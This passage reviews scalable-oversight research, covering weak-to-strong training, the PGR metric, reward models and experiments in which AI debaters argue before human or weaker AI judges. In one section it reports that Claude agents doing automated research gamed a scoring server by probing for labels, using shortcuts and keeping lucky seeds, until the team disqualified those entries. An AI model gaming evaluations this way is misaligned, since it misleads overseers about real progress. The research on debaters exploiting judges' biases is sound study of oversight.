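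Training on a narrow expert's outputs can also affect skills outside the expert's field. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a small model with strong mathematical skills to train a larger one on mathematics only. Plain training raised the larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.9 to 54.4, above the small expert's 51.8. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. A modified method reached 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0 on IFBench. The IFBench drop under plain training is too small to support much of a conclusion, but tests of mathematics alone would not have detected it.

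The most detailed test on reward models comes from *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers used three datasets of judgments about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained the teacher and student on one dataset, then tested both on that dataset and on the other two in the same category. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion taught one with 8 billion.

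With plain training, the student beat its teacher on the home dataset in nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and model family. All three failures were in the Qwen family. The gains were small, at most six percentage points on any dataset, and varied a lot between datasets. For example, the Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

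Students with plain training fell short of strong models trained on correct labels by an average of 1.0 point on their home datasets and 6.4 points on the others. The paper's title refers to this failure, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to weak supervision, so a strong model trained on correct labels from the home dataset would also have transferred badly. These students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets. The study is therefore weaker evidence against weak-to-strong training than it first appears, and more of a warning about reward models in general.

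The remedies were less consistent than in 2023. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the confidence term turned a gain of 1.7 points on the home dataset into a loss of 2.1, though it improved the student's results on the other two datasets. A method called SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose the labels, did much worse on the home datasets, where its students fell an average of 8.7 points short of the ceiling. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, because SEAM is the only method in the comparison in which the strong model helps its supervisor judge.

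Le and colleagues had more success with ANCHOR, which penalises the student when its internal representations drift too far from those it had after pretraining. When the Llama student moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, ANCHOR raised the student's gain over its teacher from 1.5 to 8.2 points. On the same pair of datasets, however, the Qwen student finished 2.6 points below its teacher.

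### Claude agents search for better methods

Most methods since 2023 have closed only part of the gap. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the student's training target is usually the teacher's own output or something derived from it. A student that matched this target perfectly would be no better than the target. The paper's method instead adjusts the student's learning using the direction in which the weak model changed during its own training. The method in *Trust Functions* (2026) learns which of the teacher's labels to trust, and the paper's title claims "near-lossless" results.

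*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the best-known near-perfect score, from a study at Anthropic in which copies of Claude working as agents did the research. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

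Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. Their best method scored 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison is loose because the two researchers only tuned known methods and worked fewer hours. The agents' result is still a large improvement on a problem that researchers had worked on for more than two years.

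Many of the successful methods relied heavily on the strong model's own judgment. One, which scored 0.93, searched without using any labels for a direction in the strong model's internal states that separated true from false, then gave more weight to the weak labels that agreed with it. Another, which scored 0.75, discarded the half of the training examples whose labels fitted worst with the way the strong model already grouped them. Such methods work when the strong model can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well before training starts.

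Wen and colleagues next tried two of the methods that the agents had found on the chat task on mathematics and code. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

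They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. So we don't know whether the 0.97 method works at that scale. The researchers think they may have elicited the model's preferences poorly, since they asked it only to choose A or B and didn't let it reason first.

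The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and others grouped solutions by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often. Agents also worked out labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, but the team caught them and disqualified the entries.

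Some of the gaming was harder to distinguish from ordinary research. Agents could train a method with many random seeds, submit all the results and build on the luckiest one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably too high, and the results on mathematics and code are better evidence.

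Even those results depended on having the correct labels from the start, because every score that guided the agents was computed from them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, have since given agents ten other problems that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception and sycophancy, and report that the strongest methods significantly reduced them. The agents' success is good evidence of how fast AI systems can improve a score, but weaker evidence about supervising work that nobody can score.

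### What the PGR hides

Suppose a method makes a student two percentage points more accurate than its teacher. The PGR is 10% if the ceiling is 20 points above the teacher, but 40% if the ceiling is five points above. The table below shows real examples from the study by Le and colleagues. Its third column can be calculated from the other two.

| Student, training data and method | Change from the teacher, in points | Ceiling minus teacher, in points | PGR |
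|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3, plain training | +1.71 | 5.3 | 32% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback, plain training | +1.74 | 2.4 | 73% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3, SEAM | −15.67 | 5.3 | −295% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful, SEAM | −3.42 | 0.26 | −1,315% |

The first two students improved by nearly the same amount, yet one PGR is more than twice the other. In the last two rows, the student that lost almost 16 points has a much better PGR than the one that lost less than four. PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, and one Qwen student scored 1,537.5%. The 45% from debate training is sensitive in the same way. Readers can't see these problems from the PGR alone, so studies should also report the three accuracies.

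A score above 100% also shows that the ceiling is only the accuracy that one strong model reached with one set of labels and one training method, and another method may do better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a weak model attempt multi-step tasks, then trained a strong model on the weak model's successes and failures. This student sometimes beat a strong model trained on expert demonstrations. But the environment had scored each of the weak model's attempts, so the student's training included a reliable signal that the demonstrations alone didn't provide. Whether the student exceeded the ceiling depends on which strong model the researchers compare it with.

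Burns and colleagues faced the same choice when they gave their reward models extra training on conversations. The extra training also improved models that learned from correct labels, so they raised the ceiling. If they had kept the old ceiling, their method would have looked better even though the student was the same.

The ceiling can also be low, so a high PGR doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On a subset of the language tasks from 2023, strong models fine-tuned on correct labels averaged 82% accuracy, so a student with a PGR of 1 would still get almost one answer in five wrong.

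Which answers are wrong matters most for oversight, and an average doesn't measure that. Two reward models for code could both be 90% accurate and have the same PGR, even if one makes mistakes at random and the other approves every program that switches off its own security log. Training can average out the random mistakes, but it will reward an assistant for exploiting the systematic one, and the final product may routinely switch off its logs.

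Teachers can easily pass on mistakes of this kind. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that weak teachers and their data often carry systematic biases, such as those related to demographic groups. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them. The 2023 experiments measured how often the student agreed with the teacher on examples the teacher had got wrong. This is useful for estimating how many mistakes the student inherits, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do.

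Few studies have used a weakly supervised reward model for training, which is where systematic mistakes would show. Burns and colleagues left this for later work. Le and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of four responses, and ANCHOR picked better ones than the other methods. But picking from four responses puts far less pressure on a reward model than a full training run does.

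### What a low or high score licenses

A modest PGR, such as the 10% in reward modelling or the 50% on language tasks, supports the claim that a strong model can do more than copy its supervisor. It is also evidence against relying on ordinary RLHF once models are more capable than their raters, because plain training on weak labels would leave much of the model's ability unused. Burns and colleagues drew both conclusions. But a modest PGR is little evidence against weak-to-strong training as an approach, since fairly simple changes sometimes raised it a great deal.

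A near-perfect PGR shows, only for the models and task tested, that weak labels with a good method are almost as useful on average as correct labels. A developer could reasonably use such a method today to save on expert labelling, after checking a sample of the results. To rely on it for a superhuman system, the developer would also need reason to think that the method can be tuned without an answer key, that the right concept is salient to the model, and that the remaining mistakes aren't ones that training will exploit. The PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences establishes none of these. The 0.94 on mathematics is some evidence that the method works without an answer key, because the agents had developed it on another task, but the researchers still had the correct answers when they retuned its settings.

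## Debate and AI assistance with human judges

Weak-to-strong training works around a supervisor's mistakes, while debate and AI assistance are meant to prevent them by helping a person judge better. Researchers can test this directly by counting how many questions people answer correctly with and without the help. One series of such tests, which used the QuALITY multiple-choice questions about 5,000-word stories, began with two failures.

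### Two failures with hurried readers

Samuel Bowman's group at New York University wanted to use QuALITY for sandwiching, with participants who lacked reading time rather than expertise. Reading a story takes about 20 minutes, and people without a time limit answer around 90% of the questions correctly. The group wanted to know whether good arguments could help people who didn't have time to read the story.

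In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had skilled human writers argue for competing answers and select key quotations. They used human writers because language models were still poor at handling long texts. Other people then answered the questions under a time limit and were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, although the selected quotations helped a little.

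Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, explained that one of the arguments was usually quite misleading, and readers couldn't reliably tell which in the time they had. He took the result as only a very slight reason to think debate is hard to use in practice.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he wrote, it would change his view of debate or of human reasoning fairly significantly. Later that year, Parrish and colleagues added a second turn, in which each side rebutted the other, and the judges still did no better. Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with so little time and discussion. The result doesn't refute Christiano's prediction, which is hard to refute because he said the debates might have to get complicated but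 didn't say how long they must be.

Beth Barnes, who had worked on human debates at OpenAI, had also tried questions about a short story and didn't expect debate to work robustly on them. Many of the questions were about what a passage implied. People infer this from style and word choice, often without knowing which words persuaded them, so an honest debater may be unable to defend a correct reading. Evidence can also be spread over ten quotations that each prove little. The honest debater then has to estimate how much each one adds and show that they don't all make the same point. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with the claim about high-school activists. However, Barnes guessed that the New York debates had failed mainly because they were too short.

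Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some non-trivial questions. He wanted to know which kinds of questions it could settle, and whether the debates that failed would at least end in a draw rather than a win for the wrong side.

### Two successes with the story hidden

The next two studies moved to the hidden-text setting, in which judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used experienced human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as debaters instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

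| Study | What judges saw of the story | Who argued | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Text, but no time to read it all | Skilled human writers | Same time limit, no arguments | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Text, but no time to read it all | Human writers, with rebuttals | Same time limit, no arguments | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | Experienced human debaters, several turns | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
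| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | Language models, several turns | No story and no debate | 88% against 60% |

The two studies differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The choice of baseline probably explains some of the difference in results. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed them would have scored 50%. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with people who just read what they could in the time allowed. If they had used consultancy as the baseline, they might have found an advantage for debate too.

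Khan and colleagues' judges improved by 28 points over direct answering. Hiding the story from them is a more likely explanation than the baseline, which doesn't account for the gain. A judge who can't see the story learns something from almost any genuine quotation, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could already look at the text. Even those judges were helped slightly by quotations, though not by arguments. To measure how much the arguments add when the text is hidden, an experimenter would have to give some judges the same quotations without the arguments.

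Debaters' skill can't fully explain why the results differ, because Parrish and colleagues also used skilled writers and paid them to argue well. But later studies found that skill mattered. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with weaker AI ones and found signs that greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered accuracy, while optimising debaters to be persuasive raised it. These findings are encouraging for debate because overseers will face increasingly capable systems, although the judges' only disadvantage in these studies was that they couldn't read the source text.

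Open consultancy is a harder baseline for an oversight method to beat, because trusting the AI system is a good strategy if the system is usually right.

### Talking to an assistant that is usually right

In the sandwiching experiments of Bowman and colleagues (2022), participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering either MMLU exam questions or, with a five-minute limit, QuALITY questions. On both tasks, they did better than the model alone and people working alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts helped.

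In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a less encouraging explanation for part of this result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. A person and a model that know different things can outperform either one alone this way, even if the person never notices a mistake by the model. The advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person did.

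*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version of the same work, draws its evidence from 399 attempts at MMLU questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

These figures are consistent with simple deference, but they don't prove it. People probably ask more questions when a problem is hard, so long conversations would correlate with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Deference also doesn't explain the results on QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern. Participants had not read the stories, so they had little knowledge of their own to use.

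Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question GPT-3.5, and the researchers told them it was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

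Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, where an overseer is most needed, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

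The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. People can therefore catch some mistakes by questioning a model. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

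### Research that makes people surer of wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

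The lists of suggested questions didn't help. Participants who received them were 73% accurate, and those who didn't were 74% accurate. In the first wave of recruits, people with the lists did slightly worse. In the second, where every correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the two groups did not differ significantly. The lists were weak, since experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

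A separate group of ten people did the research without AI assistance and also averaged 73%. So people with the AI's answer, people without it and the AI itself performed about equally well. Individual scores varied widely. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and a participant who confirms one of them may take that as support for the conclusion. In the Lojban questions, for example, a translation could be right except for a single word.

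This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The internet may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To find out how often research alone makes people surer of a mistake, the researchers would need a larger group that doesn't see the AI's answer.

If the explanation is right, it affects how developers should use any oversight method, because a judge who knows or can guess which answer the AI system prefers may favour that answer before hearing any arguments. In debate, developers can partly avoid this bias by not telling the judge which side the system would choose if asked directly. That is harder when the question is whether the system itself is safe, because the judge already knows what it will claim.

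Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple forms of assistance, neither of which was a debate with several turns. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. The studies of Michael and Khan therefore do not settle whether debate would have helped Recchia's participants.

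### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the largest experiment of the group, with 507 people from Prolific in five separate conditions. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development and another argued for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text to quote and didn't know what the participants believed. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after reading.

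The headline result comes from 92 of these people, 41.3% of whom chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The p-value, which is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028 after correction for the number of tests. Consultancy didn't help the 80 people who tried it, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

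| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

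In the second and third rows, "right after" means after the debate but before any discussion, so these people had received the same help as those in the first row. But they gained less. Together, the three groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%, so about ten points is a better estimate of what debate added than the 16 points in the first row.

The first group also started unusually low. It finished about nine points above the consultancy group, but with groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that people improved is stronger than the evidence that they became good judges, because the group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The accuracy of 92 random guesses would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

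Most of the improvement came from people who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among people who began with a correct belief rose from 62% to 70%. Debate corrected some mistakes in these groups and led few people to abandon correct answers, but those who began with the mistaken belief were still wrong more than half the time.

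Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, a participant might have to answer a question about an accident involving a supersonic aircraft. Accuracy on these questions was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing (corrected p = 1.0). They base the claim on how close this figure is to the 57.6% accuracy on the original questions. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so a large loss of benefit would also fit the data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of transfer, although a p-value of 1.0 doesn't rule it out.

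The confidence ratings may be more useful in practice. After reading a debate, people were right in 61% of all their answers and 74% of those they gave with a confidence of at least 75. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts as training data, but would have to discard many others. Discussion after the debate made people more confident but not more accurate. Voting looked better than discussion. When the researchers grouped participants in threes after the fact and took each group's majority answer, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it.

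### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but not weaker AI models. Their results with AI judges were mixed and are difficult to compare with the human results, because the commercial models already answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly without an induced belief. Debate significantly raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and three other commercial models changed little. The clearest harm was to Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All five commercial models still scored well above the human judges after debate.

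To make the starting points similar, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with false beliefs. The researchers had told models both to keep to a perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so the results may show how each model balanced these two instructions rather than how well it evaluated the arguments.

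Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, but discussion raised it from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas. One possible reason for the difference is that copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes.

### When one side slants its presentation

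Carro and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to argue for, but didn't make either side try to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested such exploitation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which appeared the same month. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without the original story, and decided who was guilty.

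In 64 of the debates, one side's arguments were slanted to exploit one of four known biases in human judgment. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but could not invent any. The slant favoured the side that accused the culprit in half of these debates and the other side in the rest, so the researchers could separate the effect of presentation from the effect of being right.

On average, the slants moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore supports a general effect but doesn't show which kind of slant a developer should guard against first.

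The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much a typical slanted argument sways people, or how often debaters would use such arguments unprompted. But the selection makes the test more relevant to training, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts also keeps the arguments that persuade the judge.

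This effect is nearly as large as the average gain from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks were very different. Slanting helped whichever side used it, including the side that was right. Liu and colleagues didn't test debates in which both sides used it, so their results don't show whether the effects would cancel out.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the slanted side. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the slant may have protected them from being persuaded by it, or people who already distrusted an argument may have been more willing to call it slanted. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that direct judges to the evidence, as researchers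 have proposed for courts, but haven't tested whether these would help.

Accuracy differed more by speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of this gap may come from the stories, because that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Experimenters can easily check this by showing the same debate in both orders.

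### What online participants can stand in for

The participants in these later studies are reasonable stand-ins for ordinary raters who compare answers they can't check. If a presentation trick works on them, a developer who trains a model on similar people's judgments has reason to worry.

The participants in these studies are poor stand-ins for people who judge AI systems professionally. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, and each person saw one main debate after a practice round. Carro and colleagues' participants also judged only one debate each. Nobody in either study could learn over many debates which arguments tend to mislead, and no specialist had to judge a problem at the edge of their own field. The questions were also simple in structure, so somebody who knew the relevant fact could answer without following a long chain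 of reasoning.

The freelancers' results show that better pay and more time don't necessarily solve this. But two people scored 90% and 88% without AI help, which suggests that a developer might gain more from choosing judges carefully than from changing the assistance they receive. Recchia and colleagues studied how those two worked and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of the pair's research, but the fine-tuning didn't make the model more accurate.

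Professional judges might be less accurate than the untrained participants were, because those participants judged debaters who were also untrained. In real debate training, a professional judge would face a model that had already learned from thousands of verdicts by similar judges.

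## Debates judged by weaker AI models

Researchers who replace the human judge with a weaker language model can run thousands of debates, show the same debate to several judges, or remove one side's arguments and ask the judge again.

Using weaker AI models as judges in place of humans changes what the experiment tests. AI judges often favour an answer because of its position in the transcript, and they may prefer text from their own family of models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to judge arguments, which would make debate look worse than it could be. But developers have trained the debaters to be honest, so the debaters may argue poorly for a wrong answer, which would make debate look better.

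### Nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets, making about five million calls to language models. Three sets used the hidden-text setting. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and the debaters saw the same material. The last set added images, which everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

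Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on all the tasks, but the comparison with direct answering was much less favourable.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
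| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges when no information is hidden from the judge, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. The two informative judges gained little or nothing from debate. One of several comparisons had a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence given that several were made. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, reaches the same conclusion, that debate without hidden information does not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly. It cites Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, which would account for Gemma's results.

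Even in the hidden-text setting, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three. Having the debaters write four drafts and submit the most persuasive one didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because choosing the best of several drafts is a rough substitute for training. When judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, their accuracy fell or stayed the same. The judges may have trusted their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters.

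The most encouraging result came from experiments in which the AI system chose its own side. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater argued for the answer it chose and an opponent argued for the other. Judges caught many more of the wrong answers than in open consultancy, but also rejected more of the right ones.

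Judging wrong answers more accurately at the expense of right ones can easily lower overall accuracy. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on its right answers cancels out more than five points gained on its wrong ones. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only wastes an example.

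### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, used newer models and a format closer to peer review. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches from both, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In another baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

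Because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything when most solutions are correct, the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. They calculated an F1 score for the verdict "correct" and another for the verdict "incorrect", then averaged the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.378.

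In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings of models on competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairings.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
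| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
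| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the original five pairings, debate beat consultancy by about 14 points for the Gemini models and the larger Qwen models, and by almost 16 for the Opus models. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen models' gain on code fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen models showed no significant gain on code, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

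Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, at least on code, because adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

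Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, a judge that saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who wants labels could skip the later speeches, though they may still be useful during training, which the experiment didn't test.

### What the critic and the judge must do

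The researchers propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarise them.

The critic's advantage over the judge distinguished the successful pairings from the others. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. The models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

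To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts. They counted a judge as checking if, for example, it worked through the critic's test case itself. Judges in the successful pairings checked in at least 91% of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates. These two judges tended to report the critic's disagreement as testimony.

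The two conditions are a hypothesis based on only five pairings, as the researchers acknowledge. In every pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether the judge's checking matters separately. If the critic knows no more than the judge, even a careful judge may gain little from the critic's claims. A better test would pair a clearly superior critic with a judge that only summarises.

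Results from the June update make it more doubtful that checking matters. The larger Qwen judge depended heavily on the critic, with a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder in general. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". The high rates of checking don't rule this out, because they came only from correct verdicts and a judge can write out a check that simply reaches the critic's answer.

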